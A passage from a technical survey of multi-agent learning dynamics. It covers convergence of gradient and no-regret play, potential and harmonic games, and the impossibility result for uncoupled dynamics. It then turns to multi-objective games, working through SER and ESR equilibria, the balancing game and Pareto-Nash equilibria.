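Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, analyse gradient play in all games with two players and two actions each. They show that either the players' policies converge to a Nash equilibrium or their average payoffs converge to the payoffs of such an equilibrium. The result assumes each player can see the other's current action probabilities. It holds for infinitely small steps and for suitable schedules of shrinking steps, including 1/k^(2/3).

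In the matching game with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, each player's average utility over a full circle is 0.5, the same as at the equilibrium. But at every point on the circle of radius 0.1, one of the players can gain at least 0.04 by deviating.

More general results about average play rely on regret, which is how much more an agent would have earned by playing the best single action in every round against the same actions of the others. A no-regret algorithm drives the average regret per round to zero. If all agents use such algorithms, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are probability distributions over joint actions in which no agent would do better on average by committing in advance to one fixed action while the others follow the distribution. In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average policies also approach a Nash equilibrium,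 as *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) recounts.

With opposed weights, the matching game has only one coarse correlated equilibrium. Suppose Row wants to match and Column wants to mismatch, and let p and q be the frequencies with which Row and Column play the first action. Row could always play Column's more frequent action and match with probability max(q, 1 − q), so the equilibrium matching frequency must be at least that, and hence at least 1/2. By the same argument for Column, the matching frequency is at most min(p, 1 − p), and hence at most 1/2. Both conditions hold only if all four joint actions are equally frequent. No-regret learners approach these frequencies whatever the size of the opposed weights, but their policies may still cycle.

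When both players have a weight of 0.8, one of the many coarse correlated equilibria puts half the probability on (L, L) and half on (R, R). Players who follow it always match and get 0.8 each, but each player's average policy is to play L half the time. If they adopted those average policies and randomised separately, they would lose this coordination, matching only half the time and getting 0.5 each.

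### Potential games

The settling behaviour with weights on the same side of 1/2 is typical of potential games. *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2011) uses the standard definition, under which a game is a potential game if one function φ of the joint action changes by exactly the same amount as an agent's utility whenever that agent alone switches actions. In a weighted potential game, the two changes only need to be proportional, with a positive constant for each agent. If agents take turns making switches that improve their own utility, every switch raises φ. A finite game has finitely many joint actions, so the switching must stop at a Nash equilibrium.

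When both weights in the matching game are above 1/2, the probability of a match is a weighted potential. More generally, if agents share a reward vector and have identical weights, their common utility is a potential for any number of agents and actions.

Agents can disagree and still have a potential. Game20 is a potential game for every pair of weights, with

φ(p, q) = pq − (1 − w)p − (2 − 3v)q

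because the slope of φ in p is Row's gain from L over R, and its slope in q is Column's. This is why players with opposed weights can settle in Game20 and not in the matching game. At (R, R) the potential is 0, and at (L, L) it is w + 3v − 2. The condition w + 3v > 2, which predicted when the learners would reach (L, L), therefore picks the match with the higher potential.

*Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to games with states. In a Markov potential game, one function of the joint policy, called the potential, tracks the change in any agent's long-run reward when that agent alone changes its policy. If every agent follows the gradient of its own reward, the combined update is therefore gradient ascent on the potential. Leonardos and colleagues prove that independent learners with exact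 gradients reach a joint policy with a Nash gap of at most ε within a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². When agents estimate their gradients from sampled play, the bound is proportional to 1/ε⁶, so halving the target gap multiplies the bound by 64. The theorem guarantees a small gap for some joint policy reached during learning, but not necessarily for the last one.

A game can be a potential game in every state and still have no deterministic equilibrium. In an example by Leonardos and colleagues, agent A receives 2 for each step in state 0, and agent B receives 2 for each step in state 1. The state stays the same if their actions match and changes if they differ. Neither agent can affect its immediate reward, so each state taken alone is trivially a potential game. But in state 0, A benefits from matching B's action and B benefits from differing, so the whole game is matching pennies,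 which has no deterministic equilibrium.

The example is also a game with a shared reward vector, (2, 0) in state 0 and (0, 2) in state 1, in which A puts all its weight on the first objective and B all its weight on the second. For other weights, the threshold is again 1/2. If both agents have a weight above 1/2 on the first objective, both want to spend as long as possible in state 0, so the discounted time in that state is a weighted potential and the convergence guarantee applies. The same is true of state 1 if both weights are below 1/2. Leonardos and colleagues also show that if the agents' actions do not affect the transitions and every state is a potential game, the whole game is a Markov potential game, which rules out the problem.

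### Making policies settle under conflict

With opposed weights, the matching game is a harmonic game, meaning that at every joint action, the agents' gains from all unilateral switches sum to zero once each agent's gains are multiplied by a positive constant. If Row is the player who wants to match, Row loses 2w − 1 by switching from a match, and Column gains 1 − 2v by switching. These changes cancel when Row's is multiplied by 1 − 2v and Column's by 2w − 1, and the same constants work from a mismatch. Potential and harmonic games are the two main components into which game theorists decompose games, and the matching game moves from one class to the other when a single weight crosses 1/2.

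Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games*, study a large family of learning rules in this class of games. In continuous time, the players stay at a constant distance from equilibrium, under a suitable measure of distance. With ordinary finite steps in two-player harmonic games, they move away from it at a geometric rate. A variant called optimistic learning reverses this drift by having each agent follow 2g(t) − g(t − 1) instead of the latest gradient g(t). This amounts to guessing that the gradient will repeat its last change. Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that the policies themselves then converge to a Nash equilibrium exponentially fast.

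In the matching game with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, plain gradient steps of 0.1 each increase the distance from equilibrium by 0.7%, while optimistic steps of the same size soon reduce it by 0.7% each. Starting from a distance of 0.1, optimistic players come within 0.001 after a little over 600 steps.

The theorem requires small steps, and the maximum step size shrinks as the constants that make the gains cancel become more unequal. At w = 0.8 and v = 0.49, the constants have a ratio of 30, so the maximum is one-thirtieth of its value at w = 0.8 and v = 0.2. Each agent also has to know what every action available to it would have earned on average, not just the one it took.

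Learning from realised payoffs alone is slower. For two-player zero-sum games, *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) gives a method whose error after T rounds is of order T^(−1/4), so reducing the error tenfold takes roughly 10,000 times as many rounds. If each player also observes the opponent's actions, the algorithm in *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) achieves the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors.

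Players can gain by not converging to a mixed equilibrium. So and Ma (2025), in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, show that if a mixed equilibrium is stable in a strong enough sense, no small joint change of policy would make every player better off, ignoring the part of each player's payoff that its own choices cannot affect. The matching game is consistent with this result. When both weights are 0.8, the mixed equilibrium is unstable, and both players gain by leaving it. When the weights are opposed, no change helps both, and the players stay at a constant distance from the equilibrium. So and Ma also prove that players near a suitably stable mixed equilibrium can approach it by moving slowly towards a softened best response, which favours the better action without playing it every time.

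### Why no simple rule works in every game

Gradient play is an uncoupled rule, which *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) defines as one in which an agent's adjustment may depend on everyone's current policies and its own utility function, but not on the other agents' utility functions. When all agents know a shared reward vector, only their weights can be private.

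Hart and Mas-Colell prove that no uncoupled rule converges to Nash equilibrium in all games, even among games that each have only one. The theorem covers rules that depend smoothly on the current policies and requires each equilibrium to attract nearby policies robustly, with all eigenvalues of the rule's Jacobian there having negative real parts. In one of their examples, three players in a circle each have two actions and want to differ from the next player. Player i earns aᵢ for differing in one way and 1 for differing in the other, with every aᵢ close to 1. At the only equilibrium, player 1's policy depends only on a₃, which is part of player 3's utility.

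The proof begins with the game in which every aᵢ is 1 and every player randomises equally.

1. Take any probability near 1/2 for player 1, and leave the other two at 1/2. Some nearby value of a₃ makes this joint policy the equilibrium, so player 1 has to stand still there.
2. Player 1 cannot see a₃. It must therefore stand still at the same joint policy in the original game too.
3. In the original game, then, a small change in player 1's own probability has no effect on how player 1 adjusts. The same holds for the other two players.
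4. The matrix that describes the motion near the equilibrium therefore has only zeros on its diagonal. Its eigenvalues sum to zero, so they cannot all have negative real parts.

The system for the matching game also has zeros on its diagonal, so its two eigenvalues sum to zero.

Despite the theorem, Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled rules can converge in special families of games, such as two-player zero-sum games and two-player potential games, and that others reach correlated equilibria in general. Memory also helps. Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* shows that uncoupled agents who experiment at random and remember the last two periods can reach a deterministic equilibrium with certainty wherever one exists, but the matching game with opposed weights has none. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) describes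 rules that use extra internal variables and learned the mixed equilibrium of the game in Hart and Mas-Colell's counterexample. Optimistic learning is a simple rule of this type, since each agent stores its previous gradient.

Sharing a reward vector does not make the general problem easier. Take any ordinary game with two players, and let A and B be Row's and Column's payoffs for a given joint action. If w and v differ at all, the following shared rewards reproduce the game exactly:

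r₁ = ((1 − v)A − (1 − w)B)/(w − v)

r₂ = (wB − vA)/(w − v)

Row's weighted sum of r₁ and r₂ is A, and Column's is B. Agents that share a reward vector but weight it differently can therefore face any difficulty that arises in two-player games.

One such difficulty is that computing an equilibrium is PPAD-complete. Scott Aaronson explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that PPAD is roughly the class of search problems that have a solution for the same combinatorial reason that every game has an equilibrium. A PPAD-complete problem is as hard as any in the class. Approximation helps only to a limited extent. According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), finding a joint policy with a Nash gap below 1/n^c, for a suitable constant c, is still PPAD-complete for two players with n actions each. A learning rule with polynomial-time steps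 that got that close in every game within a polynomial number of steps could be used to solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time.

The hardness of finding an equilibrium does not rule out a learning rule that needs little computation per step but takes exponentially many steps. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, observe that with unlimited computation, a convergent rule exists for every game, which is to choose an equilibrium and move straight towards it. Working out the direction is as hard as finding the equilibrium. They conjecture that no rule with easily computed steps converges in all games unless every PPAD problem has a fast algorithm. They prove a partial version, that no such rule can have an equally easily computed measure of progress, like the potential in a potential game, unless the complexity classes PPAD and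 CLS are equal.

### Agents that nearly agree

The formula for rewards that reproduce an arbitrary game divides by w − v, so agents with nearly equal weights can be in serious conflict only if the rewards are very large. If the rewards lie between 0 and 1, nearly equal weights guarantee a good approximate equilibrium.

Suppose that any number of agents share a reward vector r(a) in a one-shot game, with every entry between 0 and 1. Let w̄ be the average of their weight vectors wᵢ, and let a* be the joint action with the highest value of w̄ · r(a). If agent i alone switches and produces the joint action a′, the reward vector changes by Δ = r(a′) − r(a*), and the agent gains

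wᵢ · Δ = w̄ · Δ + (wᵢ − w̄) · Δ ≤ ‖wᵢ − w̄‖₁

The first term is at most zero because a* is best for the average weights. The second is at most the L1 distance between wᵢ and w̄, the sum of the absolute differences between their entries, because no entry of Δ exceeds 1 in absolute value. If ε is the largest of these distances across agents, no agent can gain more than ε by deviating, so a* is an ε-Nash equilibrium. a* also maximizes total utility, since the agents' utilities add up to the number of agents times w̄ · r(a).

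In the matching game, ε equals |w − v|. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, ε is 0.6. Column gains exactly that much by leaving a match, so the bound cannot be lower in general. With weights of 0.55 and 0.45, no deterministic equilibrium exists, but neither player can gain more than 0.1 by deviating from any of the four deterministic joint actions.

The theory of near-potential games addresses whether learners get near such an outcome. Candogan and colleagues define the distance δ between two games as the largest difference between them in any agent's gain from switching action. They then consider agents who take turns at random and switch whenever they can improve. In a game with h joint actions that is within δ of a potential game, play ends up among joint actions at which no agent can gain more than δh. This is because the gains around any closed cycle sum to zero in a potential game, so in the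 nearby game they sum to at most δ times the cycle's length, and no single gain in the cycle exceeds that total.

For agents with a shared reward vector, w̄ · r(a) is the potential of a nearby potential game, and δ is at most ε. The matching game with weights of 0.55 and 0.45 has four joint actions, so the bound is 0.4, although the players never gain more than 0.1 at a time. The factor h makes the bound weak for larger games. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions, so ε must be below 0.001 for the bound to be informative.

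This factor disappears if agents switch only when they gain more than 2ε. Every switch then raises w̄ · r(a) by more than ε. Since this value lies between 0 and 1, there are fewer than 1/ε switches, however many joint actions the game has. Play stops at a joint action where no agent can gain more than 2ε by switching.

When a game has no potential, learning can settle in it but fail to settle in a game close to it. Candogan and colleagues give two games that differ only in one payoff, which is θ in the first and −θ in the second, where θ is a tiny positive number. Improving switches lead to the only equilibrium in the first game, but in the second they cycle through all four joint actions forever, with one player gaining 2 on each cycle.

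The bound for nearly agreeing agents extends to Markov games with shared rewards. Over H steps, no entry of Δ exceeds H in absolute value, so the joint policy that is best for the average weights is an Hε-Nash equilibrium. Such games are close to team games, in which all agents have the same utility. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) covers perturbed team games within a wider class, where changes in a single function match, to within α, each agent's gain from changing its policy. It bounds the average Nash gap of agents that learn independently from their own rewards.

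When no suitable potential function is known in advance, agents can try to learn one. *NePPO* (2026) trains a candidate potential together with the joint policy that maximises it. The candidate only has to track what agents gain by deviating from that joint policy, not from every joint policy. The more closely it tracks these gains, the smaller the Nash gap.

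## A game without a Nash equilibrium when preferences are non-linear

The matching game has a Nash equilibrium for every pair of weights, even when learners cycle around it without ever converging. That guarantee depends on the weighted sum, which values each extra unit of an objective equally, however much of it an agent already has. Many preferences are non-linear. For example, a commuter who wants a trip to be both fast and comfortable gets little from one that is only fast or only comfortable. With such preferences, a finite game may have no Nash equilibrium.

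### Utility of the average, or average of the utility

Agents that randomise can apply a utility function u to their reward vector r before or after averaging. Under scalarised expected returns (SER), an agent averages its reward vectors first, so a joint policy is worth u(E[r]), where E denotes the average. Under expected scalarised returns (ESR), the agent applies u to each outcome and then averages the results, so the joint policy is worth E[u(r)].

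*On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games with Vectorial Payoffs* (Röpke, Roijers and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a commuter whose utility is speed times comfort. One day's trip has a payoff of (0, 2) and the next day's has a payoff of (2, 0). Each trip has a utility of 0, so the ESR value is 0. The average payoff is (1, 1), so the SER value is 1.

With linear weights the two criteria always agree, which is why the scalarised game is equivalent to the original:

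u(E[r]) = w₁E[r₁] + w₂E[r₂] = E[w₁r₁ + w₂r₂] = E[u(r)]

Best responses and equilibria are therefore the same under both criteria, for any number of objectives.

Under ESR, a one-shot game with non-linear utility functions still has a Nash equilibrium, because replacing each vector in the reward table with its utility gives an ordinary game to which Nash's theorem applies. Under SER this replacement fails, because the utility of a mixture of outcomes is no longer the mixture of their utilities.

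### The balancing game

Rădulescu and colleagues use a game with three actions per player to show that a Nash equilibrium need not exist under SER. Both players receive the same reward vector (x, y). Row's utility is x² + y² and Column's is xy. Because x and y always sum to 4, Row wants them to be as unequal as possible and Column wants them to be equal. Each cell below gives the vector, followed by Row's and Column's utilities.

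| | Column plays L | Column plays M | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays L | (4, 0): 16, 0 | (3, 1): 10, 3 | (2, 2): 8, 4 |
| Row plays M | (3, 1): 10, 3 | (2, 2): 8, 4 | (1, 3): 10, 3 |
| Row plays R | (2, 2): 8, 4 | (1, 3): 10, 3 | (0, 4): 16, 0 |

These values match the ones in the paper. To find the equilibria under SER, let a be the probability that Row plays L minus the probability that Row plays R, and let b be the same difference for Column. Both lie between −1 and 1. The average reward vector is (2 + a + b, 2 − a − b), so the utilities are:

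- for Row, 8 + 2(a + b)²
- for Column, 4 − (a + b)²

No joint policy can satisfy both players:

1. Whatever Row does, Column can choose b = −a and get 4, its maximum. In an equilibrium, a + b must therefore be 0, which leaves Row with 8.
2. Whatever Column does, Row can always play L if b is positive or zero, and always play R if b is negative. The distance of a + b from 0 is then at least 1, so Row gets at least 10.
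3. Row therefore gains at least 2 by deviating from any joint policy that satisfies Column.

No joint policy is close to an equilibrium. Under any joint policy, Column can gain (a + b)² by restoring the balance, and Row can gain at least 2 − 2(a + b)². The larger of these two values is smallest when they are equal, at 2/3, so every joint policy has a Nash gap of at least 2/3.

Under ESR, the game has equilibria in which Column always plays M and Row randomises between L and R. Against M, both L and R are worth 10 to Row, and M is worth only 8. If Row plays L half the time and R the other half, Column gets 3 from M and an average of 2 from either L or R. Rădulescu and colleagues give this equilibrium, but M is still Column's best response, and the pair is still an equilibrium, whenever Row plays L with a probability between 1/4 and 3/4.

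Row has to be unpredictable in these equilibria, since Column would otherwise compensate. Being unpredictable doesn't lower Row's utility under ESR, but under SER, if Row tosses a coin between L and R, the average payoff moves to (2, 2), which Column wants.

The middle action, M, matters only under ESR. Playing M gives the same average vector as playing L and R half the time each, so removing M changes nothing under SER. Under ESR, removing it changes the players' equilibrium utilities from 10 and 3 to 12 and 2.

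### What a shared signal can restore

In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint action from a known distribution and privately tells each player its recommended action. No player can gain by departing from its recommendations. Every Nash equilibrium of an ordinary game is also a correlated equilibrium.

Rădulescu and colleagues distinguish two versions of correlated equilibrium under SER, which differ in what a player averages its rewards over. In the multi-signal version, each player averages over all the recommendations it might receive. In the single-signal version, each player averages only over the outcomes possible given the recommendation it has received.

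The balancing game has no multi-signal equilibrium. The average payoff vector depends only on how often each player uses each action, not on how the players' actions are correlated, so a mediator cannot help by coordinating their play, and their incentives still conflict.

For the single-signal version, Rădulescu and colleagues propose recommending (L, M) with probability 0.75 and (R, M) with probability 0.25. When told to play L, Row expects (3, 1), worth 10. Switching to R would also give 10, and M would give 8. Column is always told to play M and expects (2.5, 1.5), worth 3.75. Switching to R would give the same, and L would give 1.75.

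However, their definition considers only switches to a single action. Column could instead play M and R half the time each and get (2, 2), which is worth 4. Recommending (L, M) and (R, M) equally often removes this incentive to deviate, because Column then already expects (2, 2) and cannot improve on it.

The single-signal version suits signals that last. Rădulescu and colleagues give the example of an electricity price that holds for an hour while agents act every ten minutes. But if the recommendation (L, M) lasted, every play would yield (3, 1), a utility of 3 for Column. Column expects 4 only because it cannot see which recommendation Row received. Once it inferred Row's recommendation from its rewards, it would switch to R and get 4.

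Rădulescu and colleagues tested the signals in 100 runs of 10,000 plays. The agents learned a reward vector for each action and used a numerical optimiser to find their best mixed policy. Without a signal, they never settled and mostly ended up choosing joint actions with rewards of (2, 2), Column's favourite outcome. With the 0.75 signal, they followed the recommendations for 500 plays and were then free to deviate. Agents using the single-signal version returned to the recommended behaviour, while those using the multi-signal version drifted away from it.

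Column could profit by mixing M and R, but this did not destabilize the single-signal runs, possibly because the agents explored too little. Each agent made only about 100 random moves per run, a third of them R. If Column's estimates started at zero, its estimate for R would still have been about 18% too low, and mixing in R looks profitable only when that estimate is less than 12% too low.

A signal can also help in games that already have equilibria. In another game with the same two utility functions, which we can call the coordination game, both players again receive the same vector:

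| | Column plays L | Column plays M | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays L | (4, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Row plays M | (3, 1) | (3, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Row plays R | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (1, 3) |

Row's favourite match is (L, L), worth 17 to Row and 4 to Column. Column's favourite is (M, M), worth 13 to Row and 6 to Column. A signal that recommends each of these half the time is a multi-signal equilibrium, even against mixed deviations. Learners who received the signal got average utilities per play of 14.99 for Row and 5 for Column, compared with 13.98 and 4.38 without it. These figures average the utility of each play, as under ESR. SER instead takes the utility of the signal's average payoff vector, (3.5, 1.5), which is 14.5 for Row and 5.25 for Column.

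### Which utility functions guarantee an equilibrium

Röpke and colleagues explain the missing equilibria by treating every mixed policy, such as playing L with probability 0.3, as a single action in a larger game. Each player then chooses from a continuum of actions and receives the SER value of the result. If the utility functions are continuous, the larger game is a continuous game, meaning that its action sets are compact and its payoffs are continuous. A Nash equilibrium under SER is a deterministic equilibrium of this larger game, and a continuous game need not have a deterministic equilibrium.

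They do always have equilibria in which players randomise over their actions, as Irving Glicksberg proved in 1952. In the balancing game, Row could toss a single coin to decide whether to play L forever or R forever, while Column always plays M. This resembles the ESR equilibrium, but with one coin toss for the whole series instead of one for each play. The arrangement works only if Column cannot react to Row's plays.

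Röpke and colleagues prove that a Nash equilibrium exists under SER if every player's utility function is continuous and quasiconcave. A function is quasiconcave if a mixture of two vectors is never worth less than the worse of the two. The proof has three steps:

1. When a player mixes two of its policies, its average reward vector is the same mixture of the two policies' average vectors.
2. The player's utility is therefore quasiconcave in its own policy, so any mixture of two best responses is also a best response.
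3. A standard theorem on continuous games then guarantees a deterministic equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

In the balancing game, step 2 fails for Row because L and R are both best responses to M, each with utility 10, but an equal mixture of them has a utility of only 8. Column's utility xy is quasiconcave when the rewards are nonnegative, so the failure is due solely to Row's preference for extremes.

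The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the coordination game has equilibria with the same two utility functions. An equilibrium may also not exist when every player prefers extremes. Röpke and colleagues give both players the utility x² + y² in a game with two actions each and separate reward vectors. A player with this utility randomises only between actions that give it identical average vectors, and in their game no two actions ever do. In every deterministic joint action, at least one player would gain by switching, so the game has no equilibrium.

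Any deterministic equilibrium under SER is also one under ESR. The reverse is true if every utility function is quasiconvex, meaning that a mixture of two reward vectors is never worth more than the better one. An agent with such a function gains nothing by randomising, so one can find all the deterministic equilibria by applying the utility functions to the reward table and checking each cell. Both results assume that each joint action always gives the same reward vector.

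Without quasiconvexity, ESR and SER may have no equilibria in common. In another of their examples, both players receive (1, 0) if both play A, (0, 1) if their actions differ and (−10, 0) if both play B. Each player's utility for a payoff (x, y) is 0.1x + xy, with negative values counted as zero in the product. Under ESR, the only equilibrium is (A, A). Under SER, a player facing A does better by playing A with probability 0.55, and it is an equilibrium for one player to do this while the other always plays A.

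The same problem occurs in the coordination game. Rădulescu and colleagues list (L, L), (M, M) and (R, R) as equilibria under SER, but only (M, M) is an exact equilibrium. Column's utility xy is not quasiconvex, so checking switches to single actions is not enough. When Row plays L, Column gets 4 from always playing L, but about 4.08 if it plays M one time in six. At (R, R), Column can raise its utility from 3 to 3.125 by playing M a quarter of the time. Both profiles have an exact equilibrium nearby, in which Row plays the same action and Column uses the better mixture. Column gains little from the change, but near (L, L) it lowers Row's utility from 17 to about 13.6.

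### Equilibria that are all dominated

In Game20, where (L, L) pays (3, 1) and (R, R) pays (1, 3), at least one equilibrium is on the Pareto front for every pair of linear weights. Mannion and Rădulescu also tried Cobb-Douglas utilities, in which the weights appear as exponents:

u(x, y) = x^w · y^(1−w)

These functions are continuous and quasiconcave for positive rewards, so an equilibrium exists under SER for every pair of weights. For some pairs, however, the grid search found only equilibria that other joint policies dominate. The evidence is numerical, since a grid covers only some possible policies. Mannion and Rădulescu still found such cases with a finer grid, but left a proof for future work.

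One such case can be worked out by hand. Give Row a weight of w = 0.1 on objective 1 and Column a weight of v = 0.56, with p and q again their probabilities of playing L. Column's best response is

q = v(3 − p)/(2 − p) − (1 − v)/(1 + p)

which rises from 0.4 when Row always plays R to 0.9 when Row always plays L. Row always prefers R unless q is above about 0.94, which Column never chooses. The only equilibrium is therefore p = 0 and q = 0.4, with the reward vector (1.4, 2.2). If the players instead chose p = 0.09 and q = 0.37, they would receive about (1.403, 2.203), which is better on both objectives. The improvement is tiny, but it proves that this pair of weights has no Pareto-optimal equilibrium. With w = 0.1, the same is true for values of v from just above 8/15 to about 0.58.

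Mannion and Rădulescu repeated their learning experiment with these utilities, again with 100 runs per weight profile. With w = 0 and v = 0.5, 90% of runs reached the only equilibrium, in which Row always plays R and Column plays L a quarter of the time. Their results table gives its reward vector as (1.25, 1.25), but it should be (1.25, 2.5). With w = 0.61 and v = 0.48, linear learners had split almost evenly between the two matches. With Cobb-Douglas utilities, 73% of runs reached the equilibrium where Row plays L, 13% reached the one where Row plays R, and the other 14% ended too far from either to count.

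### Learning with a model of the opponent

Agents who do not know each other's utility functions can still watch what the others do. Zhang, Rădulescu and colleagues (2020), in *Opponent Modelling for Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games*, added this ability to the actor-critic algorithm. The modelling agent estimates its opponent's policy from the frequencies of its last 100 actions and learns a reward vector for every joint action. It then adjusts its own policy to raise its SER utility against the estimated opponent. In the coordination game, with 100 runs of 3,000 plays, the joint actions occurred in these shares:

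| Who models the opponent | (L, L), Row's favourite | (M, M), Column's favourite | (R, R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 26% | 65% | 4% |
| Row only | 71% | 17% | 1% |
| Column only | 19% | 74% | 2% |
| Both | 56% | 29% | 3% |

A player gets its favourite match more often when only it models its opponent. Some of this advantage may come from faster learning, because modelling agents store the exact reward vector of a joint action after seeing it once, whereas the others move their estimates by only 5% per play.

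When Row plays L, a modelling Column plays R about 16% of the time, although R yields (2, 1) and can only lower its utility. A non-modelling Column correctly mixes in M instead. Playing R one time in six would be optimal if the rows and columns of the reward table were swapped, so an indexing error may have affected the modelling runs.

Rădulescu and colleagues extended the study to five games, with 30 runs of 3,000 plays for each pairing of algorithms. Three games have equilibria: the coordination game, a two-action version of it, and a game whose only equilibrium is (L, M). The other two are the balancing game with and without its middle action. Some agents also predicted how the opponent's policy would change, using a Gaussian process, which fits a smooth function to a few observations and estimates the uncertainty of the fit. These agents then improved their own policies against the predicted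 opponent.

In the games with equilibria, most pairings reached the listed equilibria and avoided (R, R). In the game where (L, M) is the only equilibrium, two modelling agents, one of which also predicted policy changes, played it about 99% of the time. In the coordination game, prediction helped Row steer play towards (L, L) more than modelling alone. Looking more steps ahead did not give an agent its preferred outcome more often.

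In games without equilibria, Zhang and colleagues found that plain modelling gave no significant advantage and could hurt both agents if the learning parameters were badly tuned. In *A Utility-Based Perspective on Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, Rădulescu (2020) describes its effect as neutral at best. The actor-critic agents in the larger study mostly ended at joint actions with payoffs of (2, 2), which favours Column.

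Policy-gradient agents with prediction behaved differently. In the balancing game, Row played L and R about equally often while Column played M. In the game without M, both players used L and R equally often. Rădulescu and colleagues describe these outcomes as approximate correlated equilibria, which the agents found without a signal. But the average vector is still (2, 2) in both games. Row gets 8 and could get 10 by always playing L, so the Nash gap under SER is 2, three times the smallest possible gap. Both outcomes are exact equilibria under ESR, but the agents were supposed to optimise SER.

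### Which criterion suits a user

The usual advice for choosing between SER and ESR is to look at how often the user experiences the result. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, recommend SER for a company that processes large numbers of videos a day and cares about average power use, throughput and delay. A patient goes through a course of treatment once and never experiences the average outcome, so ESR fits better. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) also uses the patient example this way. Studies of repeated games, such as *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities* (2024), tend to use SER because the players care about their results over many rounds.

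An objection to ESR is that it can choose an action whose average reward is dominated. *AETDICE* (2026) has a suitable example, with three actions and a utility of log x + log y. The first and third actions are each worth log 9 and the second log 16, so an ESR agent chooses the second. Reward vectors of (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9) would produce these values. Tossing a coin between the first and third would then average (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) on both objectives.

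The objection is decisive for the video company, which does receive something close to (5, 5). It has little force for the patient, who would end up with either (9, 1) or (1, 9) and considers both worse than a guaranteed (4, 4). The opposite objection applies to SER, which would rank the coin toss above (4, 4) for the patient.

*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises ESR for a different reason, that it can express only preferences that take the form of an expected utility. For example, an ESR agent never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its outcomes. Column has such a preference in the balancing game under SER, since (4, 0) and (0, 4) are each worth 0 to it and an even mixture of them is worth 4.

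Players in the same game may also need different criteria. Röpke and colleagues describe two residents who share a small gym. One goes occasionally and judges each workout separately (ESR), while the other is an athlete who wants a balance of running and weightlifting over time (SER). In the only equilibrium, the occasional visitor always runs and the athlete alternates evenly between running and lifting, which gives the athlete a utility of 6.25. If the athlete judged each workout separately, running and lifting would each be worth 4 and there would be no reason to alternate. A deterministic equilibrium under SER remains an equilibrium whichever players switch to ESR, but a mixed equilibrium may not.

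Mertens and colleagues argue that a single user may need several criteria at once. In their example, three workers share three tasks that expose them to a toxic substance. A large dose in one day is harmful, and so is a moderate dose every day for a month. The most skilled worker receives an average of 17.5 units per day on the most toxic task, below the 25 at which the daily harm function rises fastest. Over a 30-day month that adds up to 525, above the corresponding monthly level of 400. The next most skilled worker would receive a dose of 28 from a day on the same task, which is above the daily level. A schedule therefore must balance daily harm against monthly harm, and neither SER nor ESR alone takes both into account.

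## Markov games with vector rewards: equilibria for all weights at once

With linear weights, SER and ESR agree, and every finite Markov game has a Nash equilibrium for every weight profile. But an analyst who does not know the weights cannot write down the scalarised game. In *Equilibrium points in games with vector payoffs* (Shapley and Rigby, 1959), Fred Rigby recalls meeting this problem in a military study. One side was moving forces and the other was trying to delay them. Each pair of strategies led to a delay and some losses, which had to be traded off because both would matter in a later battle. Rigby's group failed completely to estimate the exchange ratio between delay and losses, so it solved the game for several arbitrary weightings, then brought the problem to Lloyd Shapley.

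In *Equilibrium Points in Games with Vector Payoffs*, Shapley (1956) worked out which strategies can be stable in one-shot games when nobody knows the weights. Lin and colleagues extend this theory to Markov games and add an algorithm that collects data before anyone states a weight.

### Stability without weights

At a Pareto-Nash equilibrium, no agent acting alone can improve one objective without giving up some of another. This is the condition that ruled out nothing in the matching game. A weak Pareto-Nash equilibrium requires only that no agent acting alone can improve all of its objectives at once, so every Pareto-Nash equilibrium is also a weak one. Shapley called the two concepts strong and weak equilibrium points.

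How much these concepts rule out depends on the game. For the two commuters, all four combinations of taxi and train are Pareto-Nash equilibria, because every switch either saves money but takes longer, or saves time but costs more. In Game20, neither mismatch is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium. At (L, R), for example, Row can move from (1, 2) to (1, 3), which raises one payoff without lowering the other.

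Pareto-Nash equilibria tend to be numerous. In Ismaili's model of random games, each agent has β undominated responses to any combination of the others' actions, and a game with n agents has βⁿ deterministic Pareto-Nash equilibria on average. With five agents, three actions each and β = 2, an average of 32 of the 243 joint actions are equilibria. If each agent has a single best response, as in an ordinary game, the average is 1.

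The definition lets a deviating agent randomise. Ismaili gives the example of one agent with three actions, worth (1, 4), (2, 2) and (4, 1). No single action dominates (2, 2), but tossing a coin between the other two gives (2.5, 2.5) on average, so (2, 2) is not a Pareto-Nash equilibrium. Ismaili considers this a flaw, since a risk-averse agent might well prefer a certain (2, 2), and proposes a looser definition that accepts any mixture of actions that no other single action dominates. Under the looser definition, some equilibria are not optimal for any linear weights. For example, (2, 2) becomes an equilibrium although no weight vector ranks it first.

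### The scalarisation theorem

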